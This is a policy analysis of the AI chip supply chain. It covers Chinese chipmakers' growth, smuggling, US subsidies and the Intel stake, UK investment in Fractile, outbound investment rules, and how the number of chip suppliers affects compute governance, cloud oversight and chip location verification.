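Cambricon moved its production to SMIC and found plenty of customers. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.53 billion yuan ($530 million), two and a half times that of Cerebras. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) attributes the result partly to strong demand in China for domestic chips. Other Chinese designers are growing too:

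| Company | Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | Growth in a year | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 14.96 billion yuan | 58% | 2.85 billion yuan |
| Cambricon | 9.53 billion yuan | 107% | 3.72 billion yuan |
| MetaX (forecast) | 2.54–3.11 billion yuan | 106–151% | 0.59–0.72 billion yuan |

Hygon also sells general-purpose server processors, so its total isn't all from AI. 郑 (2026) calculates in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that MetaX, a GPU designer that lost 346 million yuan in the same months of 2025, may have made a small loss again in the third quarter.

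The stock market is still an important source of money for these companies. Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Enflame applied for a Shanghai listing the same month. Cambricon now depends much less on investors because it can pay for its next chip out of sales, which Graphcore never could. It spent 1.23 billion yuan ($184 million) on research and development in nine months, only 13% of its revenue.

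Direct subsidies are a small part of Cambricon's income. *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026) reports that it received about 123 million yuan from the government in those nine months. That equals 3% of its profit. The government may help Cambricon much more in ways that don't appear in its accounts, for instance by supporting SMIC or encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

Cambricon's accounts also suggest it is worried about supply. Its inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the start of 2026 to 11.7 billion at the end of September, equal to about 18 months of its total costs at the current rate. Its advance payments to suppliers quadrupled to 3.0 billion yuan. The company financed more than half of this increase by owing its suppliers more. Its customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, so Cambricon bears most of the risk if the chips don't sell.

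Cambricon is targeting total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. If its fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, its 2026 revenue will be about 13 billion yuan. It would then need to average 43 billion in each of the next two years, more than three times the 2026 figure. Large stocks of parts would help, but SMIC and memory makers would also have to expand greatly. Investors may have doubts, since Cambricon's share price fell by 37% between the end of June and 23 October.

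### Huawei's output and China's share of computing power

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, though it publishes little about its production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China. This ranking uses the chips' rated speeds, which they may not reach in practice.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. This is around 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 5 million for Google alone. The Chinese total includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so if Huawei sold nearly all of its chips in China, it can't have supplied much more than 1 million H100-equivalents in all.

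Epoch AI leaves Cambricon out of its total for China, but this makes little difference. Cambricon had revenue of 4.6 billion yuan, or about $690 million, in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 costs $17,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, Cambricon's revenue would represent sales of about 41,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Cambricon charged half as much, its sales would add less than a tenth to China's total.

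The estimate also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist, who estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024, though they consider the number very uncertain. Adding 100,000 H100s would raise China's total by 10%, while the same number of A100s, which are about a third as fast, would raise it by 3%. Smuggling continued in 2025, with reports of shipments worth several billion dollars. At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

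Smuggling on this scale could help a single Chinese developer a great deal, but it couldn't close the gap with the United States. The 5% figure counts only chips that Chinese companies own, so it leaves out the chips they rent abroad, which may be a more important omission.

### Holding China back or building up its suppliers

China's small and falling share of AI compute is the best evidence that the controls have held it back. American companies' enormous spending would have reduced that share anyway, but the controls made it harder for Chinese companies to keep up by cutting off their access to Nvidia's best chips, to TSMC for their own designs, and, from December 2024, to most foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cambricon's revenue in its record quarter was about 0.5% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in roughly the same months.

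Critics argue that the controls also direct money and customers to a separate Chinese supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged this risk in 2023, in answer to a comment that the controls had given Chinese suppliers a big boost. It wrote that the controls "may give PRC indigenous providers an opportunity" to fill gaps in the market. It explained that it had aimed the controls at products that China needed but couldn't make. By that reasoning, each product that Chinese companies learn to make weakens the controls.

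Huawei's rise supports this argument most directly, since Epoch AI says Huawei overtook Nvidia because official Nvidia exports paused after the H20 restrictions. Cambricon's recent growth is weaker evidence than it seems. Its revenue rose by 104% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Nvidia's rose by 103% in about the same period without any protection from foreign competitors. General demand for AI chips could explain most of Cambricon's growth, although Cambricon might not have had so many customers in the first place if they could have bought freely from Nvidia.

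The controls probably both reduce the total computing power that Chinese companies can get and raise the share of it that comes from Chinese suppliers. So far the first effect looks much larger, because Huawei and Cambricon haven't come close to replacing the chips Chinese companies could otherwise have bought. That could change if SMIC and Chinese memory makers expand as much as Cambricon's revenue target requires.

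If US officials license H200 sales to China, Chinese developers get more computing power now, but Huawei and Cambricon lose orders. Refusing the licences does the reverse. Officials can at least attach conditions to H200 licences, such as testing in the United States and checks on users, which they can't do with chips that SMIC makes for customers in China.

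## Government money for chip companies and limits on private investors

Besides controlling chip exports, the United States pays companies to build chip factories at home, owns about a tenth of Intel, and restricts American investment in Chinese chip companies. Britain has begun to buy shares in chip startups.

### Subsidies for factories in the United States

In 2022, American companies led the world in chip design, but only about 10% of commercial chip production was in the United States. Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for plants that make chips, packaging, materials and chipmaking equipment. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all won awards. The $39 billion is more than twice what venture investors put into AI chip companies in 2025. But a single leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, so the Commerce Department, which runs the programme,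 meant the money to attract private investment rather than pay for whole projects.

The US Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) limits the business that recipients of the funding can do in China and other "countries of concern". For ten years after an award, they may not add cleanrooms, production lines or other space that would raise a factory's capacity there by more than 5%. A plant with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a year could add a line for at most 5,000 more.

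The limit is looser for chips of the 28-nanometre generation or older. Companies may expand existing plants for these chips, and may build a new one if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in that country. Accelerators and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) don't qualify, because the exception excludes modern transistor designs and stacked chips.

Recipients also cannot do joint research with Chinese companies, or license know-how to them, in technologies that the department considers sensitive. A recipient that breaks these terms may have to repay its entire award. Some companies asked for milder penalties for research violations, but officials answered that the Act requires full repayment. Because officials worried that a company could collect the money through one subsidiary and do the research through another, they can also penalise a recipient for what its related companies do.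 In that case, they may settle for less than the full sum.

These terms don't require anyone to package chips in the United States. Officials let recipients keep working with packaging and testing companies in China, which the industry couldn't easily replace. A processor made in an American factory may still have to go abroad for packaging.

The subsidies can also spread production across countries without spreading it across companies. Akimitsu estimates that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors. Moving a quarter of that output to TSMC plants in the United States would lower the concentration index calculated by country from about 8,500 to roughly 5,500, but wouldn't change the index calculated by company. Such plants offer some protection against an earthquake or a blockade, but TSMC could still raise prices or favour its largest customers.

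It is unclear whether companies would have built some of these plants without government money. The department wrote in 2023 that the investments "would not occur otherwise", but that is hard to prove, and demand for AI chips has since given every chipmaker a reason to expand. Without the money, though, they might well have expanded somewhere else. Akimitsu notes that US competition authorities have no power over foreign-controlled chokepoints, which leaves subsidies and export controls as the main tools.

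The subsidies also work somewhat like an insurance premium, and they are small compared with the possible losses. Nvidia's data centre sales in one recent quarter were nearly three times the programme's entire budget, and most of those sales depended on TSMC. If TSMC's supply were lost, American plants that replaced even a modest part of it would be very valuable, provided that packaging and memory were still available.

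### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the US government converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares. Intel had won awards of $7.9 billion for its factories and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US military. By then the government had paid out $2.2 billion, according to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). The government used the remaining $8.9 billion to buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company.

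The government paid $20.47 a share. Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the purchase price was 17% below the market price and the government had a paper gain of about $1.9 billion. If the earlier $2.2 billion is included, the government paid about $25.60 a share, slightly more than the market price.

Taxpayers did better under the Intel deal than under the original plan, which gave them no shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued before the deal that the government should get equity for its money (Fortune, 2025). Intel's other shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company for money that Intel had expected to receive anyway if it met certain goals.

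The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that the government can buy another 5% of Intel at a discount if the company sells most of its manufacturing business. This option would make it more expensive for Intel to give up its factories.

The deal is open to suspicion of favouritism because the Commerce Department, which acquired the shares, also decides on export licences for Intel's competitors. Intel had little freedom to refuse, since President Trump had attacked its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as unfit for the job weeks before (Price and Liedtke, 2025). Intel warned shareholders of possible "adverse reactions" from foreign customers, investors and partners, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* (2025).

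There is still a reasonable case for supporting Intel in particular, because it offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging. A stronger Intel could make supply less concentrated in one company, which new TSMC plants can't do. But the original grants could have served that purpose without making the government a part-owner of a company it regulates.

### Britain's investment in Fractile

In November 2026, the UK government bought a stake in a much younger company, Fractile, which did not yet have a commercial chip. The government's Sovereign AI fund and the state-owned British Business Bank joined Fractile's $720 million funding round.

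The round would probably have succeeded without public money, because private investors were willing to fund it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* that Fractile's valuation had risen from roughly $1 billion to $7 billion in six months. The other investors included BlackRock and Alphabet's CapitalG, and Anthropic had reportedly expressed interest in becoming an early customer.

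How much the government invested in Fractile is unclear. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* describes investments of about £1 million to £10 million on market terms. But the Telegraph reported that the fund was putting hundreds of millions of pounds into Fractile, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. At a valuation of £5 billion, £10 million would buy 0.2% of the company and £200 million would buy 4%. The larger sum seems less likely because it would use two-fifths of the £500 million fund.

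"Market terms" suggests that the government received much the same kind of shares as private investors, with few special conditions. But it wanted more than a financial return. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) presents the investment as a way to reduce dependence on overseas suppliers and keep jobs and profits in Britain.

A small stake can't guarantee any of this. SoftBank bought Graphcore, the previous British hope in AI chips, and a shareholder with 4% couldn't by itself stop a similar sale of Fractile. Fractile could still help with supply if its design works, because its own stacked memory would replace scarce HBM.

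### American money in Chinese AI companies

While governments were funding chip companies at home, American investors were helping to finance AI companies in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, found that 167 US investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, 17% of the total. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money those companies received, the Taipei Times reported.

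The 37% includes money that Chinese and other investors put into the same deals as Americans, and the data don't show how much came from the Americans. It also covers AI companies of every kind, not just chip designers. Based on the two percentages, deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with about $35 million for other deals. Americans may have helped companies raise more money, or they may have preferred companies that were already large.

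Some of the investors were chip companies. Qualcomm's investment arm took part in 13 of the deals and Intel's in 11. The venture firm GGV Capital took part in 43, the most of any American investor.

Investment in the other direction was much rarer. An earlier CSET study found that Chinese investors took part in only 2% of investments in US AI companies in 2019, down from 5% in 2016. The United States could already review such investments through CFIUS, the committee that examined G42's stake in Cerebras, but it had no comparable system for American investment abroad.

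### Which chip deals the United States restricts

President Biden ordered such a system in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The US Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains that American investors bring money and may also give a company management advice, contacts, prestige and easier access to other investors.

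The rule applies to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States. It covers purchases of shares in private companies, some loans, joint ventures and new subsidiaries. Depending on what the Chinese company does, the investor must either stay out of the deal or report it to the Treasury within 30 days of completing it. These are the main categories for chips, based partly on the list in Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*:

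| Chinese company's business | Banned | Must be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chips at or above the main US export limits | All other chips |
| Manufacturing | Advanced chips, including processors at 16/14 nm or below | Less advanced chips |
| Packaging | Advanced packaging | Other packaging |
| Tools | Chip design software, EUV technology and some other equipment | None |

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 4% of a private accelerator startup in Shanghai. It first has to find out how fast the startup's chip is and how large. The rule uses the same limits as the export controls (a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92):

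| 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chip area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 trillion | 2,800 | 700 mm² | 4.0 | Report |
| 350 trillion | 2,800 | 400 mm² | 7.0 | Banned |
| 600 trillion | 4,800 | 700 mm² | 6.9 | Banned |

A US fund may invest in a Chinese startup whose chip is large but slow, as long as it reports the deal. If the startup later designs a chip that reaches 600 trillion operations a second, the fund can't join the startup's next private funding round. If the US government has put the startup on the Entity List, as it did with Biren, the fund can't invest even if the chip is slow. An investor that breaks these rules risks fines or criminal charges, and the Treasury can force it to sell its stake.

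The fund could still buy shares in a Chinese chip company on a stock exchange if the shares came with no special rights. The Treasury was mainly concerned about investors who supply both money and help, and someone who buys shares from another shareholder normally supplies neither. The exception matters because Cambricon and Biren have both gone public.

### A wider ban

In December 2025, Congress gave the restrictions on outbound investment a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act extends them beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. It lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it. The existing rule stays in force until the Treasury replaces it, which it must do by 13 March 2027.

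The Treasury proposed the replacement on 22 October 2026. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that it would ban investments in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and in optical components for AI data centres. Investors would have to report deals with makers of any other chip, and of testing equipment and older manufacturing tools. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) notes that a deal that would otherwise only need to be reported would be banned if the company is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The proposal exempts investments of $50,000 or less and most purchases of listed shares, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

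The proposal would also make it harder for a company to escape the limits by moving its headquarters. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American investment in Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore. The new definition would be based on where a company does most of its business.

The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts only about 100 reports under the rule in 21 months, or 57 a year. In 2024, the department estimated that the rule might affect up to 318 deals a year, at a total compliance cost of $4.2 million to $9.2 million. The department deliberately chose a high estimate, so the low number of reports doesn't prove that investors are hiding deals. Many may have stopped investing in Chinese chip and AI companies, which would make the rule more effective than the number of reports suggests.

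A more serious objection to the investment rule is that other investors can replace the Americans, as the Treasury admitted in 2024. Chinese chip designers can still raise money from state funds and the domestic stock market. They most lack access to advanced factories and memory, which money from an American fund can't buy. The rule has therefore probably limited China's computing power much less than the export controls have.

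Supporters reply that the United States shouldn't help a military rival even if others will. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues that capital can speed up the development of military technology as surely as a transfer of know-how can. American investors' advice and contacts may also be harder to replace than their money.

China's Foreign Ministry objected to the proposal and urged the United States to respect market principles. China is also developing its own limits on investment abroad, and Rhodium Group says the truce between the two countries is already shaky. European investors face no such ban, so Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

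### Conditions on AI itself

None of the conditions described here requires a chip company to make AI safer. The CHIPS Act terms limit business with China, and the Intel deal gives the government almost no say in what Intel makes or who buys it. The British fund lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" and computing hardware among the five sectors it wants to invest in, so it treats safety as a type of business to support rather than a condition of funding chip companies.

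The outbound investment rule comes closest to oversight of AI. The Treasury learns from investors' reports who is financing Chinese chip and AI developers. The current rule also bans investment in some AI developers based on how much computing power they used to train a model, a common way to identify the most capable systems. The Treasury now proposes to drop that test and ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single threshold. In 2024, the Treasury rejected a ban on the whole sector because it would do much more economic damage.

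Governments could attach more conditions to chip subsidies. The CHIPS Act allows the Commerce Secretary to set whatever terms he considers appropriate, and companies have already accepted ten years of restrictions related to China in return for subsidies. A similar contract could, for example, require a company to keep records of who buys its most powerful chips.

But most of the subsidies go to manufacturers, which know who designed a chip but often not who will use it. Designers such as Fractile will know their customers better, but a government with a few percent of the shares can't impose such a condition on its own. It would have to negotiate one before investing, and a startup with many private offers could turn the money down.

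## Whether funding more chip makers makes AI harder to govern

Compute governance depends partly on there being few companies to govern. Sastry and colleagues, who set out the case for it in 2024, name four properties of AI compute that data, algorithms and talent mostly lack:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.
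- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. By contrast, the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory, but nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent.
- It comes from few suppliers, which also makes it easier to find, count and withhold.

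The argument from these properties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips.
2. Only a few companies can make those chips.
3. Those companies answer to governments that cooperate with one another.
4. Therefore, rules for a few companies can reach most advanced AI.

Funding new chip makers could change how many companies make AI chips and which governments regulate them. It has little effect on how many chips advanced AI needs, though more efficient training methods might reduce that number.

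### Cheaper and more scattered training

The computing power used to train notable AI systems grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers had to spend far more on chips.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to train today and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, about 740 chips would be enough, and a rule that covered only the largest clusters would miss the model. Some specialised models may be dangerous even though they take little compute to train.

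The usual reply is that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so new abilities will probably still appear first in large clusters. Governments would then have some warning before developers with fewer chips could match them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments use the compute they can control to prepare defences against what others might do with the compute they can't. This is a good reply, but it means that compute governance mostly gives governments time to prepare.

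Developers might also learn to train a model across many small sites. If they divided 20,000 H100s among 100 sites, each site would draw only about 255 kilowatts, which is much harder to notice than one site drawing 25 megawatts. But they would still have to buy or rent all 20,000 chips. Scattered training therefore makes inspecting data centres much less effective, but has less effect on control over chip sales. If it becomes practical, governments will depend even more on having few suppliers.

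### Rival suppliers and smuggling

The strongest objection to relying on a few cooperative suppliers is that export controls encourage other countries to develop their own suppliers. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* argues that broad restrictions risk pushing supply chains away from American technology. The 2022 controls covered China and a few other countries, but the rules issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports to all but 18 countries.

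One counterargument is that a rival supply chain takes a long time to build. EUV machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. SMIC can make advanced chips without them, but less efficiently. Huawei had probably supplied no more than about 5% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

Cooperation among governments is also incomplete. In December 2026, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the act would stop exports of several critical tools that China can still buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

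Even companies that obey the rules can lose track of their chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. The 660,000 estimate is roughly a third of China's computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

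The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. If Huawei supplied another 5%, rules for suppliers in cooperating countries could still cover about nine-tenths of AI compute, which supports the conclusion that such rules reach most advanced AI. But the smuggled chips could fill 33 clusters of 20,000 H100s each, so the rules may still miss a determined developer.

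### What each kind of new chip maker changes

To oversee every chip, a regulator only needs to supervise a group of companies that together handle all the chips. The smallest such group is usually at the step of the supply chain with the fewest companies.

A simplified supply chain has four large chip designers, one foundry (TSMC) and three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The table shows how a new company changes the number of companies a regulator would have to cover at each step.

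| New company | Designers | Foundries | HBM makers | Weakened premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Designer that uses TSMC and HBM | 5 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Designer that uses another foundry and no HBM | 5 | 2 | 3, but they miss the new chip | Few companies can make the chips |
| Foundry outside the cooperating countries | 4 or more | 2, one of them out of reach | 3 or more | The companies answer to cooperating governments |

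OpenAI's Jalapeño is a new chip made by TSMC with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It gives buyers another choice, but a regulator can still find every chip by checking one foundry.

Groq's newer chip uses no HBM and comes from Samsung, so a regulator that watches only TSMC and the memory makers would miss it. But Samsung answers to a cooperating government, so the regulator can cover the chip by adding one foundry. Designs like this also need many chips to run a large model, which makes big installations easier to notice. Cerebras's chips also avoid HBM, but all their wafers come from TSMC, so a regulator could track them there.

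A foundry outside the cooperating countries is a much bigger problem. Adding SMIC to the list of foundries to regulate doesn't help if SMIC's government won't enforce the rules. Other governments can still withhold machines, parts and design software, but this works only until SMIC can get them elsewhere. After that, those governments can no longer regulate SMIC or any designer it serves.

Whether funding chip makers makes AI harder to govern depends more on which country controls the new factories than on how many new chip designers there are. Venture investors mostly fund designers, so they usually add companies without adding a foundry. American subsidies pay for factories owned by TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which are all under the authority of cooperating governments. Chinese state funding for SMIC does the most to make AI harder for other governments to govern.

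The number of chip designers matters for rules about what a chip must contain. Nvidia and Google supply most AI computing power, so officials could apply such rules to most of it by dealing with two companies. If a dozen startups took over half the market, officials would have to examine a dozen more designs, each with its own software.

### The case against concentrated supply

Competition specialists see the same concentration as a danger. According to Akimitsu's summary, Vipra and Myers West wrote in 2023 that one or a few companies monopolise key points in the supply chain for AI compute. A company that controls a bottleneck can refuse to supply a rival further down the chain. A series of monopolies can also be worse for buyers than a single integrated one, because each adds its own markup, raising the final price and reducing output.

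Concentration also means a single failure can disrupt supply. Akimitsu cites research finding that, in natural disasters, customers lost the most when a supplier's product was specialized and hard to replace. Japan's 2011 earthquake also affected the suppliers and customers of the companies it hit.

A dominant company may also gain power over regulators. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market.

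Chip tracking shows how this might happen. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The story relies on the account of Foster, who supports the requirement, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, officials who face one dominant supplier depend on it to tell them what is possible. If there were several strong competitors, one might win business by proving that tracking works.

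People who want to use compute to govern AI can't simply dismiss this argument, because they want governments to have much the same power. The political scientists Farrell and Newman distinguish a "chokepoint effect", the ability to cut others off from a network, from a "panopticon effect", the ability to gather information from it. Sastry and colleagues want governments to use the first for enforcement and the second for visibility. They acknowledge that governments could also use this power to suppress dissent, and that powerful companies might use it for their own benefit. They would exempt small-scale computing from the rules and have governments review the rules regularly.

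One reply is that US antitrust authorities have no power over TSMC or ASML. Akimitsu finds that most public attention goes instead to AI models and cloud computing, which are much less concentrated (the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI models is about 1,150). If so, antitrust and compute governance conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly act on different companies.

Antitrust law and AI safety can still conflict among AI developers, because competitors that agree to slow down or withhold a product may break the law. Senators tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the 2026 defence bill, and the debate over AI safety gave the effort new significance (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

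### Competition at one step and control at another

Governments might meet both aims by encouraging many designers to compete while checking chips at a few foundries. They would also want more than one foundry, in case one failed. A simple model shows what they gain and lose with each additional supplier:

chance of losing every supplier = pⁿ

chance that at least one lets restricted chips through = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

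Here n is the number of suppliers, p is the chance that any one of them stops production in a given year, and q is the chance that any one of them lets restricted chips through. With made-up values of 2% for p and 5% for q, the results are:

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 14% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 40% |

Adding a second supplier provides most of the protection against losing all production, while each additional one raises the chance of a leak. Two or three foundries in cooperating countries may therefore be better than one or ten.

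The model assumes that suppliers fail independently, which wouldn't be true of two foundries in Taiwan. It also leaves out how much each supplier produces. A second foundry could replace the first only if it had spare capacity, and a leak from one of ten small suppliers would probably be smaller than a leak from a monopoly.

Subsidies for Intel and for Samsung's American plants fit this compromise fairly well, as does venture funding for chip designers. But two or three foundries could still charge high prices or favour their largest customers. A government that relied on TSMC to check chips might also hesitate to challenge TSMC's market power. Acting on different steps therefore reduces the conflict between the two aims but doesn't remove it.

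### Cloud providers as a point of regulation

Chip makers often don't know what their customers do with the chips. Cloud providers know more, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them as intermediaries, much as governments require banks to check customers' identities. Cloud providers would secure AI models against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and cut off those that break the rules.

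Providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. They could probably use these to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a customer has used. They would need to see the customer's code and data to tell what data a model was learning from, or whether its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities.

Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, so regulating cloud providers also involves few companies. New chip designers hardly change that if they sell to the same five. But Groq and Cerebras run their own cloud services, so each adds another cloud provider to regulate.

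A bigger difficulty is that some cloud providers also develop AI, so Google, for example, would have to report on its own training runs. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use, but a government would need its own way to check the reports. They also warn that AI development could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules.

Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition, because the rules would cover only providers that can support very large workloads and customers that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on them. That seems reasonable for customers, but a small provider that wanted to serve customers that large would have to set up the same checks as Google or Amazon with far less revenue to pay for them.

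### Checking where a chip is

Some proposals would build part of the oversight into the chip. The most developed is location verification, which is meant to show officials where a chip goes after export. They have no reliable way to know this now. GPS isn't suitable because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main alternative. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

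distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network may have caused it. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

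A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a device in Singapore to answer location checks in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method correctly recognised up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests. In another approach, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, neighbouring machines continually check that the others are still there, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group.

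None of these methods shows who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without moving it, and the chip would still pass every location check. Location checks therefore need to be combined with rules for cloud providers.

Research groups outside the chip industry have studied whether such checks are practical. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, found that a delay-based, software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

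Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more cautious in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and think the checks would mainly give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. They favour delay measurements backed by physical inspections, with a certified third party running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### The Chip Security Act

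The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to help officials verify whether a chip had been illegally diverted, using methods that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

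The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, such as delay-based checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, points out that a company could move incriminating items away before the auditors arrive, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's description of the 2025 Senate bill.

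Nvidia has objected to kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require kill switches or other mechanisms that hinder a chip's function. Sastry and colleagues discuss remote enforcement, including chips that stop working when a licence expires. But they warn that attackers could exploit such a feature, and think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects to tracking, arguing that it doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

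By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

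The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. According to McGuire, it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote on the bill as early as that week, but it still needed the approval of both houses and the president's signature.

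### Whether small makers could afford it

Software for location checks costs a company about the same however many chips it sells. If it cost $1 million, Nvidia would have spent about 15 cents on each of the roughly 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold by October 2025. Graphcore, whose 2022 sales equaled the price of about 330 chips, would have spent about $3,000 per chip, more than a third of the chip's price.

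But $1 million is at most 2% of what a thrifty startup spends on its first chip, and 0.2% of Cerebras' 2025 revenue. A startup that can afford to design an accelerator can probably afford this too, especially if a third party runs the servers for the whole industry.

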